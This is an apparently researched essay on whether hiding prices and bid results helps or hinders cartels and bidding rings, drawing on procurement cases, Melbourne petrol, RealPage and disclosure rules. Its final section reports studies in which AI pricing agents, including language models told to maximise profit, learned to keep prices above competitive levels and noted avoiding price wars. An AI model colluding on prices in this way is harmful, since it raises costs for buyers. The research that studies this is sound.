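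Lu and colleagues review eight earlier empirical studies of various kinds of auctions, which split evenly on whether more information helps the auctioneer. One of them, by Athey and colleagues, found that sealed bidding for timber can bring in more money than open bidding. But open bidding changes what firms see while they are deciding what to bid, so the comparison doesn't directly test what they do with the results afterwards.

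The Kumatori ring ran for a long time in a town that published all the bids, so publication didn't prevent collusion there. Without a comparison to a similar town that kept its losing bids secret, we can't tell whether publication helped the ring.

American spectrum auctions show more directly how bidders can use public bids to communicate. The government sold many radio licences at once over several rounds, and bidders could see one another's offers. Cramton and Schwartz reported in 2000 that some bidders used the last three digits of a bid, which barely changed its value, to identify themselves or a licence on which they would retaliate. A rival could read the message and withdraw. These bidders were buyers too, so the government lost revenue. A single sealed bid leaves no time for such an exchange, but firms that bid repeatedly for public contracts could send similar messages through their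 published losing bids.

Private buyers have more freedom to choose what to disclose, and many show bidders very little. *Rank Feedback in Procurement Auctions* (Elmaghraby, Katok and Santamaría, 2012) cites a manager at Ariba, a large company that runs auctions for businesses, who said that more than 70 per cent of the company's auctions showed bidders only their rank. A supplier in second place knows it has to lower its price to win, but not by how much. The wide use of rank-only auctions doesn't prove that they get buyers a lower price, since buyers may have other reasons to keep suppliers' prices confidential. With only two suppliers, each can also work out from its rank who is winning.

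## When does hiding information help sellers?

Colluding sellers don't always need to see one another's prices, though economists usually cite Danish concrete as a warning that they do. Several cartels have deliberately kept some information from their own members. At the Italian meetings of a European cartel in isostatic graphite, a material used to make electrodes and semiconductors, the firms passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales. Each firm could then work out its own market share from the total without seeing any other firm's.

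*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes European cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene whose members reported their figures to an outside body, which sent back only totals. These cartels were already breaking the law, so they are unlikely to have hidden individual figures in order to comply with it.

### Why a seller might prefer not to know

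In a hypothetical example, firm A sells in one town, North, and firm B in another, South, and they have agreed to stay out of each other's towns. Demand in each town is strong about half the time, and a strong month is nearly always followed by another. South yields a profit of 100 in a strong month and 40 in a weak one. A can take that profit for a month by undercutting B, but B will notice at once and start a price war that costs A 80 in present value.

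If A knows nothing about South, it can expect at most 70 from invading, the average of 100 and 40, and probably less because it also has to guess which price to beat. So it stays in its own market. But if the firms exchange their prices and sales every month, A can wait until South has had a strong month, invade, and expect nearly 100. B can do the same to A, and the agreement breaks down because both firms are well informed.

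The exchange gives the firms little in return. Without it, A would still notice B selling in North, and A doesn't need South's sales figures to set a price in North. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a general version of this result under three main conditions. First, each firm can always tell when a rival has entered its home market. Second, information about other markets doesn't help a firm set its price at home. Third, the firms know one another's costs, so they can punish an intruder by charging no more than cost. Under these conditions, better information about rivals never makes the most profitable division of the market easier to sustain, and can make it harder.

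If firms sometimes miss an intruder, a cartel may do best with a moderate amount of information. In one of the paper's two-market examples, better information makes both intruders easier to catch and foreign demand easier to judge. With no information, an intruder that wins no sales goes unnoticed, while with perfect information it can pick the best month to invade. With moderate information, it may misjudge demand, win no sales and still be caught. The longer strong and weak periods last, the less information the cartel should want, because last month's sales are then a better guide to this month's.

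The concrete producers in Aarhus competed for the same builders, so they had much more to gain from monitoring each other than A and B do. The theory limits how far the Danish lesson applies but doesn't refute it.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also give a more surprising example where privacy helps a cartel even though demand and costs never change. One firm has to alternate between high and low prices, and its rival would enter its market if it knew when the next high price was coming. But their proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, which means the firms care very little about the future. They say a more complicated scheme would widen the range.

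### Did real cartels hide figures for this reason?

The copper-tube cartel is probably the best match. It ran from 1988 to 2001, and its members had between 65 and 80 per cent of the European market. A main aim was to protect each large producer's home market, and a designated leader in each country decided on price changes there. The cartel shared less detail as its organization improved. At first, the firms gave their sales by country to one person, who put them in a spreadsheet. From January 1998, a statistical bureau collected the figures and returned only totals.

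The timing fits the theory less neatly. In the theory, intruders must be easy to spot while the cartel is hiding its members' figures. Each country required its own certification label on the tubes until at least 1995, which made foreign tubes easy to spot, but the documented move to totals came three years later.

Another, simpler explanation is that firms may report their sales more honestly if their rivals will see only a total. Sugaya and Wolitzky accept that this is plausible, but point out that some cartels could check their members' books and so didn't have to rely on honesty. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on pooled figures also divided markets by territory or customer, compared with 10 of 20 others. With so few cases, the difference is not statistically significant.

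### The secret bid in Kumatori

In the Kumatori construction ring, the firm chosen to win kept its bid secret from the other members. Kawai and colleagues show that such a firm can earn more by choosing its bid partly at random and not telling the others. A member considering cheating then can't be sure how low it must bid to win.

Suppose, in the same units as before, that the work costs nothing and the ring can make a disobedient member lose at most 0.3. If everyone knows the winner's bid in advance, it can't be higher than 0.3, or another member will undercut it. Suppose instead that the chosen winner secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to bid 0.3 or just under 0.6, while the others bid 0.6. A cheat can bid just under 0.3 and always win, or bid just under the higher bid and win half the time. Either way, its average gain is no more than 0.3, so the punishment is enough to cancel it.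 The average price rises to about 0.45, which is 50% higher than when the winner's bid is known.

The winner would rather always bid high, so it needs a reason to bid low half the time. The ring could provide one by giving a firm fewer turns to win later if it bids high.

Like the mediated schemes, this scheme fails if the secret leaks or if the buyer hides the losing bids. The town could therefore have helped the ring catch cheats by publishing all the bids it received, while the ring's secrecy made cheating less tempting.

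### A petrol retailer loses sight of its rivals

In Melbourne, five large petrol retailers shared every station's price every 15 or 30 minutes through a platform run by Informed Sources, a data company. Drivers couldn't see this data. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued the company and the retailers in August 2014, alleging that the platform helped the retailers coordinate prices. Coles, one of the five, settled in December 2015 by agreeing to leave the platform when its contract ended the following April, which would cut off its access to the shared data. The Commission called this "an extremely positive step" for competition.

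Margins rose. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, conclude that Coles's lack of information committed it to its prices, which softened competition across the city.

Under the settlement, Coles lost access to its rivals' prices. The other four retailers stayed on the platform and could still see prices at most Coles stations, because Informed Sources immediately sent people to collect them by hand, at 75 stations a day at first and 98 by June. Informed Sources also had to offer its data to makers of consumer apps, but none took it up, so drivers got no new price information.

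One retailer's ignorance might raise everyone's prices. Suppose two stations are at opposite ends of a road, each with half the customers and a margin of 4 cents a litre. While both can react at once, neither can gain by charging more. But if the first station must commit to a price that the second can see and respond to, the standard model predicts that the second will match half of any increase. Knowing this, the first raises its margin to 6 cents, and the second raises its own to 5.

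The first station now has only 37.5 per cent of the customers, but its profit rises by an eighth, and the second station's profit rises by more than half. Each would therefore prefer the other to be the ignorant one, which may help explain why no retailer had left the platform voluntarily. The model doesn't require the stations to collude, although Byrne and colleagues show that some models of collusion give the same predictions.

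Coles behaved much as the model suggests. Melbourne's petrol prices move in cycles, with a sudden jump every few weeks followed by a slow fall towards the wholesale price. In the first tenth of a cycle, the average Coles station cut its price 1.7 times while Coles was on the platform and 0.5 times after it left. Its rivals cut their prices as often as before, but by smaller amounts. At the bottom of the cycle, all five retailers' margins had been about zero while Coles was on the platform. After it left, Coles's margin fell only to 5.5 cents a litre and its rivals' to 1.8 cents.

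### How large was the effect?

The detailed figures come from an earlier version of the study with the same title, a working paper by Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023). It estimates that margins rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its large rivals. Weighted by how much petrol people bought, margins rose by 51 per cent at Coles and by 12 to 24 per cent at its four large rivals, so the introduction's figure of around 50 per cent for these increases fits Coles better than the others.

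| Retailer | Margin weighted by sales (cents a litre) | Share of drivers who mostly used it, 2015 and 2017 | Change in estimated daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coles | 7.8 to 11.8 | 44.4% to 29.7% | +4% |
| BP | 8.1 to 10.1 | 11.7% to 13.3% | +51% |
| Caltex | 7.1 to 8.1 | 15.0% to 14.5% | +54% |
| Woolworths | 7.1 to 8.0 | 18.3% to 21.2% | +38% |
| 7-Eleven | 7.0 to 7.8 | 3.9% to 7.9% | +49% |
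| Smaller sellers | 3.0 to 4.6 | 6.7% to 13.3% | +77% |

The margin and profit columns compare the ten months to February 2016 with the ten months from May 2016. Together, the sellers earned about A$33 million more a year in the later period, or roughly A$24 for each household with a car. Coles received only about 7 per cent of the increase.

The price data cover hundreds of stations every day, but the market shares come from a survey of only 180 Melbourne drivers in 2015 and 165 in 2017. Coles's share fell by a third, too large a drop to attribute to chance. The paper also reports that the shares of Coles's rivals rose by 45 per cent on average, but this average gives every seller equal weight. Much of the average increase comes from 7-Eleven, which went from about 7 drivers in the survey to 13. The rivals' combined share rose from 55.6 to 70.3 per cent, an increase of about a quarter.

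The profit estimates are less certain still, because they rely on a model of where drivers buy petrol. Caltex's estimated profit rose by 54 per cent, although its margin rose by only about 15 per cent and its share in the survey fell slightly. Most of that gain must come from extra sales that appear in the model but not in the survey.

The published article's abstract states the same conclusions but gives no figures. After the article came out, the University of Liverpool, a co-author's university, published a summary titled *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026). The summary repeats the working paper's figures for margins in cents, market shares and profits, but not the 50 per cent figure.

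Like the Danish study, this one compares prices before and after a change, with no unaffected city as a control. Coles left the platform nationwide, and Sydney's prices changed similarly. The Australian evidence is still considerably stronger, because the researchers have years of earlier prices, daily wholesale costs and a change in Coles's behaviour that its rivals didn't share. However, Coles's prices moved away from its rivals' in March 2016, a month before its contract ended. Coles may have lost access to the data early, but the researchers don't know whether it did. The Commission had retained two of the researchers in connection with the case, and 7-Eleven had retained a third.

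### Would removing two retailers have worked?

The Commission had also hoped to disrupt the sudden jumps in price. Leading a jump is risky because the first retailer to raise its prices loses customers until the others follow. *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, a second working paper by Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024), finds that the jumps took an average of 5.6 days to complete both before and after Coles left.

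Coles led price jumps more often after it left the platform. It had the most stations moving ahead of the market in 9 of 16 jumps, compared with 1 of 11 while it was on the platform. Coles could no longer watch for others to move, but it knew that they were watching its stations and would follow quickly. Not seeing their prices may even have helped the group by settling who should lead.

Removing two retailers might have caused more trouble, because neither could count on the other to notice if it raised prices first. Suppose each earns 10 a day while prices are low and 18 once both have raised them. If only one raises its prices, it earns 2 and the other earns 14. A retailer that thinks the other is equally likely to raise its prices or wait expects to earn 10 by raising its own and 12 by waiting, so both will probably wait and prices will stay low.

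In the paper's model, this holds however many retailers remain on the platform, provided that leading is costly enough. If a lone leader in the example earned 8 instead of 2, raising prices would be the less risky choice. Even if a lone leader earned only 2, the two could raise prices together if each were confident that the other would. The prediction that they wouldn't depends on the assumption that sellers avoid the riskier choice, and nobody has tried the remedy.

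The remedy would also be fragile, because it works only if the two retailers cannot see each other's prices, and a public app with live prices could undo it. But such an app would also help drivers leave a station that raised its prices first, making it less profitable to go first. Byrne and colleagues suggest that an authority could tell drivers where and when to buy without publishing all the prices behind the advice.

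### An adviser that reports only weak demand

Sellers can also give their information to an intermediary that controls what they learn. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's later model of a shared pricing algorithm, only the algorithm receives data on the state of demand each period, and it gives the firms whatever information lets them earn the most from colluding.

Undercutting is most tempting when demand is strong, because a firm can take more sales from its rivals. Firms that know demand is strong may have to lower the collusive price to remove the temptation. The algorithm can avoid this by reporting weak demand accurately without distinguishing moderate demand from very strong demand.

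For example, suppose two firms have no costs and a discount factor of 0.56. At a price of p, buyers want 6 − p units when demand is weak, 8 − p when it is medium and 10 − p when it is strong, and each level is equally likely. The table shows the best collusive prices the firms can sustain under three rules.

| What the algorithm tells the firms | Price in weak demand | Price in medium demand | Price in strong demand | Average joint profit |
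|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact level of demand | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 14.5 |
| Nothing | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Only whether demand is weak | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 16.5 |

Under the last rule, firms that are told only that demand isn't weak treat it as 9 − p on average and charge 4.5. They would cheat if they knew demand was strong, but they don't because demand might be medium, in which case cheating would gain them less. When demand is medium, their price is higher than the 4.0 a monopolist would charge if it knew the level of demand. Buyers do worse under this rule than under either of the others.

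In general, too, the most profitable algorithm reveals demand below some cut-off and hides its exact level above it. Compared with revealing everything, this raises the price at some levels of demand and never lowers it. The same logic applies to costs, except that the algorithm hides their exact level when they are low. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention the Kumatori ring as a possible example, with the contractors' association as the intermediary that knows what a job will cost.

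Their main modern example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords. The US Department of Justice sued it in August 2024, alleging that it combined competing landlords' private data to reduce competition. RealPage made it easier for landlords to accept its recommendations than to reject them, and didn't show them the detailed data behind its advice. One study found that landlords who used the software cut rents sharply during the financial crisis and charged slightly more than non-users in other years, roughly as expected if the software reports bad news precisely and good news vaguely.

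This is weak evidence about RealPage's reasons, however. An executive at one landlord said RealPage made the data anonymous because of the risk of a collusion case. Sugaya and Wolitzky have no direct evidence that RealPage withheld data to stop landlords from undercutting its recommendations. Their model also leaves out landlords who don't use the software, who are the large majority nationally. And hiding strong demand doesn't always help sellers. In a version of the model where the firms sell different products and demand is linear, they earn most when they have all the algorithm's information.

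### Hiding the same figures from every seller

Britain tried hiding information more even-handedly. In 2014 its Competition Commission concluded that the three largest cement producers in Great Britain were coordinating. The remedies that followed required the industry to wait at least three months before circulating figures for total cement production and sales. Producers also had to write to each customer about its own price, instead of sending all customers the same letter announcing a price rise.

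The two rules deal with different problems. A producer that knows total sales can work out its own market share, and may take a sudden fall in that share as a sign that a rival is undercutting it. A general letter lets rivals learn of a planned price rise before it happens. Stopping such letters takes little information from customers, because a letter about their own price would give them almost everything a general letter does.

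The three-month delay is harder to judge. Danish concrete prices were also published about three months late, and publishing them still seems to have raised prices, but they were the prices of individual plants. Sellers can learn much less about who gave a discount from a late national total. The effect of either British rule would be difficult to isolate, because the remedies also required the largest producer to sell a cement plant, which could have changed prices by itself.

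The Australian result is evidence against denying information to one seller while its rivals can still observe that seller. It doesn't apply to rules like these, because they leave no producer as the only one without information. Kumatori and the pricing algorithm show the risk of secrecy controlled by the sellers or their adviser, who can hide whatever makes cheating tempting and keep whatever exposes it. A ring doesn't get that choice when the buyer withholds bid results, although its members may still share the results privately.

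Market-dividing cartels are the hardest case for an authority because, in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, hiding sales figures can help the cartel whether the sellers or the authority hides them. If cement producers each kept to their own region and could easily spot an intruder, a rule that hid regional sales from all of them equally could make the arrangement more stable. Before restricting such data, an authority would need to know whether the sellers are competing for the same customers or have divided them up.

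## What does a buyer lose by keeping awards secret?

A public buyer that hides its bid results from a cartel usually hides them from everyone else. Losing bidders can't check that the cheapest offer won, and a local newspaper can't find out that one firm has repaired every road in the county for ten years. Public purchasing averages about 12 per cent of GDP (Chassang and Kawai, 2025, *Collusion in Public Procurement*), so secrecy hides a lot of spending.

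### Officials who favour a supplier

Suppose three firms bid 90, 95 and 100 to clean a town's offices. The rules say that the lowest price wins, but an official gives the job to a friend who bid 100. Both losers will know they were cheaper if the town publishes the winning price, but not if it publishes only the winner's name. The town doesn't need to publish the losing bids to expose this kind of favouritism. Unfortunately, publishing the winning price can also help a cartel catch a member that cheats.

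Disclosing the losing bids matters when the losers won't complain, perhaps because they are colluding with the winner or hope the same official will choose them next time. Someone outside the market then has to notice that lower bids lost. Where officials also judge quality, outsiders need the quality scores too, since a bid of 100 can legitimately win over one of 90.

There is some evidence that outsiders do examine published procurement data. In July 2015, the European Union began offering its procurement notices as a bulk download, according to the procurement lawyer Sanchez-Graells in *Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes*. The notices were already public but hard to collect. Duguay, Rauter and Samuels (2023) compared contracts above and below the EU's size thresholds in *The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement*. After the release, officials became more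 likely to award the larger contracts through open bidding. This was consistent with closer scrutiny by campaign groups and investigative journalists.

Open bidding leaves an official less room to pick a friend, but it doesn't prove that bribery fell, because the official can still write the specification to suit one firm. Bribes rarely show up in procurement data, so *Measuring the benefits of open contracting* (2021), which covers reforms in countries including Mexico and Paraguay, studies corruption risks instead.

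### More bidders, and some worse ones

Publicity also attracts firms that the buyer wouldn't have thought of inviting. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) studies US Department of Defense contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000. The department has to advertise a contract on a central website if it expects the value to exceed $25,000. Advertising raised the number of bids by about 60 per cent and lowered the price by 6 per cent.

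The winners of advertised contracts were also, on average, 60 per cent further from the buying office and 14 per cent less likely to be small businesses than the winners of unadvertised ones. The advertised contracts were 7 per cent more likely to run over budget and 8 per cent more likely to run late, mostly because the extra bidders were less reliable. Officials may have been favouring local firms when they didn't advertise, and Carril and colleagues do estimate that buyers prefer their existing suppliers, but some of that preference was probably based on knowing who does good work.

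Most of the damage was in services and complex jobs. Carril and colleagues calculate that the Department should advertise nearly all its simplest purchases and few of its most complex ones. Doing so, they estimate, would cut its average costs by 1.5 per cent, or $104 million a year.

Italian results are harder to interpret. An early version of Coviello and Mariniello's *Does Publicity Affect Competition?* found that advertising a tender across a region instead of only locally raised the number of bidders by half and cut the price by a further 5 per cent. Carril and colleagues report that the 2014 version found a smaller increase, of 3.3 bidders on an average of 36. They say it also found lower prices and no effect on delays. The main analysis covers auctions in which a bid close to the average wins, so it is a poor guide to auctions that the lowest bid wins.

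Both studies concern advertising a contract before the award, which a buyer could do while still keeping the bids secret afterwards. Past results help a newcomer judge whether a contract is worth bidding for. A cleaning firm that could do the job for 80 has good reason to bid if it reads that last year's winner charged 100.

The EU's bulk release is a better test of this. In a working-paper version of their study, Duguay and colleagues found that the release increased the number of bids per contract. Acquisition Talk's *Can open data improve procurement outcomes?* (2020) quotes their finding that prices also fell, but that firms finished late and renegotiated the price more often. These problems were worse with new suppliers, complex projects and contracts awarded on price alone.

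A low winning bid may therefore be well below what the buyer finally pays. Britain has begun to publish the payments as well. Under the UK government's *Guidance* (2026) on contract payments, most public bodies must report quarterly on each payment above £30,000 and link it to a contract and a supplier. The rule covers purchases that began on or after 1 April 2026. The threshold applies to each payment separately, so a supplier that receives £20,000 a month never appears in the reports.

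### What losing bidders and other buyers need

A losing bidder can use the result to challenge the award or to bid better next time. Under the UK government's *Guidance* (2024) on assessment summaries, each loser gets its own score on every criterion, with reasons. It also gets the winner's scores and reasons, though the buyer can remove confidential details from these. Under the government's *Guidance* on award notices, the buyer then publishes an award notice and waits at least eight working days before signing. If a firm brings a legal challenge and notifies the buyer in that time, the buyer can't sign until the case ends or the court allows it.

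Officials may add advice on improving future bids. The guidance suggests this is particularly useful to small firms and newcomers, but offers no evidence that their later bids improve.

The buyer can send all of this feedback privately, but even private feedback can reveal prices. Suppose a buyer awards up to 40 points for price, calculated as 40 times the lowest price divided by the bidder's own price. A firm that bid 120 and got 30 points can work out that the lowest price was 90, even if the buyer has blacked out every price in the letter.

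Other buyers mostly want to know whether they are paying too much. A checklist in the OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025) tells officials to compare the prices other authorities get and to contact colleagues who have recently bought something similar. They can do this confidentially, but a public record makes it much easier to know whom to ask. The checklist gives no estimate of the savings. A published total may not help much, because a buyer can learn little from the price of a £2 million cleaning contract without knowing how many buildings it covers.

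### Finding a bidding ring in the bids

Losing bids are most valuable to someone looking for collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi used them to look for bidding rings among firms competing for the Japanese government's construction contracts in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (2014). The government set a secret reserve price for each job. If every bid was above it, officials announced the lowest bid, without naming the bidder, and asked the same firms to bid again, usually about half an hour later. About a fifth of auctions went to a second round.

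Members of a ring typically choose the winner beforehand, and the others bid high to make the auction look competitive. The chosen firm should therefore stay lowest in the second round, however close the first round was. Competing firms that were almost level in the first round should each have a fair chance in the second. The test follows from this difference:

1. Take the auctions that went to a second round and rank the first-round bids.
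2. Keep those in which the gap between the two lowest bids was less than 1 per cent of the reserve price. If the reserve price was 100, bids of 104 and 104.6 would qualify.
3. Count how often the runner-up beats the leader in the second round. Competing runners-up should manage it at least half the time, because they know how narrowly they lost, while the leader doesn't know that anyone was close.
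4. Make the same comparison between the second- and third-lowest bidders, to check that firms this close together really are similar.

The runner-up beat the leader in only 56 of 2,160 auctions, or 2.6 per cent. The third-lowest bidder beat the second-lowest in 2,555 of 5,218, or 49 per cent. Both counts include ties. Leaving out the 478 ties in the second comparison lowers its figure to 44 per cent, still far above 2.6 per cent. If lower costs alone had kept leaders ahead, second-lowest bidders should usually have stayed ahead of third-lowest ones too.

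The margins are even more suspicious. In hundreds of auctions the runner-up lost the second round by a tiny amount, but it almost never won by a tiny amount. This pattern is hard to produce without knowing what the leader will bid. Some runners-up then bid much less in a third round, so they could have afforded to bid low enough to win the second.

Kawai and Nakabayashi also ran a version of the test on each firm separately, and about 1,000 firms failed. These firms had won $8.6 billion of work, for which taxpayers paid an estimated $721 million too much. In the published version (Kawai and Nakabayashi 2022), the suspicious firms won about 37 per cent of all projects, up from nearly a fifth in the earlier version. About 90 firms that the authorities had prosecuted showed the same pattern. Failing the test doesn't prove that a firm colluded, though, because up to one honest firm in twenty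 can fail by chance.

The test needs every bid from both rounds, a way to tell which bids came from the same firm, and the reserve price to put the gaps on a common scale. Japan published all of this after each auction. The table shows what outsiders could do with less data, assuming they still had the reserve price.

| What the buyer publishes | What outsiders could learn from the test |
|---|---|
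| The winner's name, with or without the winning bid | Nothing, because they can't see the runner-up |
| The winning bid and the average losing bid | Nothing, because they can't see how close the runner-up was |
| Every bid, with new bidder codes for each auction | Whether collusion is common, but not who is involved |
| Every bid, with permanent bidder codes | Which codes look suspicious |
| Every bid and name, a year late | Everything, a year late |

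Tests for auctions with no second round need the losing bids too. In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) measured how far each bid was from the best rival bid in about 78,000 national and 7,000 municipal auctions. Very close losing bids were surprisingly rare. A winner could therefore have charged slightly more with little risk of losing, and a competing firm wouldn't normally pass up that chance. In three of four known rings, this pattern disappeared once the authorities began to investigate. Firms in the fourth initially denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for a while.

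The tests miss a lot of collusion because their designers try not to accuse honest firms. In *A Study of Bid-rigging in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto (2022) estimate that at least about 5 per cent of Indonesia's electronic auctions weren't competitive. They couldn't reject the hypothesis that firms in Georgia, Mongolia, Malta and California were competing, but that doesn't show that they were.

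Firms can also learn to evade a test for collusion. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) identified 242 Japanese construction firms with suspicious bids and wrote to a random selection of them, explaining the test and its result. The test then no longer detected collusion among the firms that got a letter. But their prices didn't fall significantly, and more of their bids were too high to have any chance of winning. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms probably kept colluding and hid the evidence. An authority that wants to keep using a test should therefore be careful about telling suspects how they failed it.

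### What current rules require

The OECD guidelines warn against publishing more than the law requires. They advise buyers not to open bids in public and to conceal the number and identity of bidders during the tender. Stigler thought public bid openings were ideal for helping colluding sellers catch price-cutters. The guidelines also tell buyers to leave "competitively sensitive information" out of the published result. Their checklist doesn't specify whether that includes a losing price, so officials have to decide.

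In Britain, the award notice names the losing bidders if the contract is above £5 million, and gives only the number of bids if it is below that. The buyer must publish the value of most contracts within 30 days of signing, and a copy of any contract above £5 million within 90 days, according to the UK government's *Guidance* on contract details. The published value can differ from the winning bid because it includes options that the buyer may never use. The guidance mentions no duty to publish losing prices.

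Under *Information and notices*, part 8 of the Procurement Act 2023, a British buyer can withhold a figure only if it is a trade secret or its release would be likely to harm somebody's commercial interests. There must also be an overriding public interest in withholding it. A supplier's claim that the figure is confidential isn't enough. A buyer that withholds a figure has to disclose that it has done so.

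The EU's main procurement directive, from 2014, requires an award notice within 30 days of the contract. The notice includes the winner, the number of bids, and either the winning price or the highest and lowest bids that the buyer considered. A losing firm can ask why it lost and what relative advantages the winner had. Buyers may withhold details that would harm a firm's legitimate commercial interests or might prejudice fair competition, so they can lawfully take the risk of collusion into account. Since 25 October 2023 the notices have had to follow standard electronic forms, which Sanchez-Graells describes in *Urgent* as an open standard for publishing procurement data.

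American federal buyers have traditionally opened sealed bids in public, so every bidder learns every price. In negotiated purchases, a losing firm can learn the winner's price but not the other losers' prices or anyone's trade secrets. The government is now rewriting these rules, but *FAR Overhaul*, the revised text on publicity, still provides for notices of contract opportunities and awards on a central website.

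But proposals from June 2026 would end the requirement to announce awards above $5.5 million publicly and replace it with a different disclosure system, according to ASA's *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* adds that firms protesting to an agency could get edited copies of the agency's evaluation and award decision. The public might then learn less about awards, although losing bidders would learn more. In *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, the law firm Wiley expected the final rules to take effect in 2026.

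### Can a buyer publish only part of the record?

One compromise is to name the winner at once and publish the losing bids a year or two later. Researchers can wait that long, and losing bidders can still get private feedback in time to challenge the award. But the delay may do little to hinder a bidding ring, because patient sellers can deter cheating even if they detect it years later.

Publishing the average of the losing bids seems worse. If there are only two losing bidders, each can work out the other's bid from the average. They may be colluding, yet outsiders looking for collusion can't work out either bid.

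Coded names help only if bidders can't recognize the codes, and in the Dutch flower auctions they could. New codes for each auction would be harder to follow, but a ring could still see from an unexpectedly low bid that somebody had cheated.

The buyer could instead give the full record to an auditor and the competition authority but not to the sellers. The OECD recommends this for the buyer's reference price, its own estimate of what a job should cost. The auditor and the authority would still have all the data needed for the statistical tests. Agencies in several countries, including Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, already screen bids, according to Chassang and colleagues. The records would have to come straight from the bidding system, or a corrupt official could alter them first.

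However, this arrangement depends on the auditor examining the data. Japan's competition authority brought four construction cases from the period in which two economists, using public data, found about 1,000 suspicious firms. Giving independent researchers confidential access would reduce the risk of missing collusion, but it wouldn't help a newspaper, or a firm deciding whether to enter the market.

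No one seems to have field-tested delayed disclosure, averages, coded names or auditor-only records in public purchasing. The Dutch flower experiment comes closest, but it removed the winners' numbers instead of changing them.

Chassang and Kawai describe two ways Japan has tried to disrupt rings without hiding bids. Some municipalities introduced minimum prices, which limit how far a ring can cut prices to punish a member that cheats. Where collusion was likely, winning bids fell and more firms entered. The construction ministry began to score proposals for quality as well as price. Prices fell, apparently because a ring could no longer be sure that its chosen firm would win. In a competitive market, Chassang and Kawai would have expected this change to raise prices.

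Subjective scores also give a corrupt official more room to favour a friend, so the public has more reason to want to see them. Scoring didn't end collusion, since the 242 suspicious firms in the letter experiment were bidding in auctions that used it.

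## Do AI sellers depend on seeing each other's prices?

People ran nearly all the cartels and bidding rings described so far, and most of these groups needed their members to see enough of one another's prices or bids to detect cheating. Firms now leave a growing share of pricing to software. In simulated markets, such software often charges more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Whether hiding prices would prevent this depends on how the software sets them.

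### How software learns to charge more

Calvano and co-authors gave the best-known demonstration in 2020, using a trial-and-error method called Q-learning. Each seller's program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for every possible price in every situation, such as a given pair of prices last period. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and corrects its estimate using the profit it earns. Two such programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one undercut the other, both prices fell and then gradually recovered, as in tacit collusion among people.

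In a second study, from 2021, the programs could not observe their rivals' behaviour or the state of demand. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) reports that the programs still colluded, with temporary price wars much like those in Green and Porter's model.

Q-learning programs need a lot of training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that language models avoid these problems. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told language-model agents to maximize long-run profit and let them keep notes between rounds. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and their notes often mentioned avoiding price wars.

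### When only one seller can see

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, start from a model in which a seller notices a rival's deviation only with probability ρ. Let C be a seller's profit per period from colluding, D its profit in the period when it cheats, and N its profit under competition. A seller will keep colluding if its discount factor satisfies

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

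If C is 10, D is 15 and N is 6, the seller needs a discount factor of at least 0.56 when its rival always notices, and 0.83 when the rival notices a quarter of the time. If the rival never notices, no discount factor below 1 is enough.

They then ran pairs of language-model sellers for up to 1,000 rounds. Each agent saw its own prices, sales and profits. The main comparison was between runs in which both agents also saw the other's past prices and runs in which only one did. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's demand formula, assuming both sellers charged the average price.

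| Language model | Who saw the rival's prices | Average price | Above the competitive price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | Both | 1.80 | 22% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | One | 1.58 | 7% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-mini | Both | 2.31 | 57% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5-mini | One | 2.09 | 42% | 0.32 |

The DeepSeek result fits the model well. In a typical run, the agent without data held its price at 1.60, and the other responded by settling at 1.55. The GPT-5-mini result is harder to interpret. With full information, the agents charged so much more than a monopolist would that they earned little more than the competitive profit of 0.22. Taking away one agent's data lowered the price, which helped buyers but probably also raised the sellers' profits.

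The DeepSeek pair ended up rather like the Melbourne petrol retailers after Coles lost sight of its rivals' prices, but prices rose in Melbourne and fell in the experiment. This may be because Melbourne's margins had regularly fallen to about zero, whereas the DeepSeek agents would otherwise have charged close to the monopoly price.

When a buyer withholds bid results, no seller sees them, but Keppo and colleagues report no market in which neither agent saw the other's prices. Demand in their market also had no random element, so even an agent without price data could learn something from a sudden fall in its own sales. In real purchasing, it would learn less from a lost order.

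Ye tested another kind of one-sided information, using Q-learning programs that always saw each other's past prices. Demand was strong or weak at random, and both programs observed which it was before setting a price. Very patient programs charged the same high price in both states. Moderately patient ones charged much less when demand was strong than when it was weak, because strong demand increased the immediate gain from undercutting.

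If only one of two moderately patient programs could see demand, this second arrangement collapsed. The informed program cut its price when demand was strong, the other reacted as if its rival had cheated, and the price wars that followed kept prices low in both strong and weak periods. Here, seeing the rival's prices helped end the collusion, because the uninformed program couldn't tell why they had changed. A pair that charges one price whatever the demand would not have this problem.

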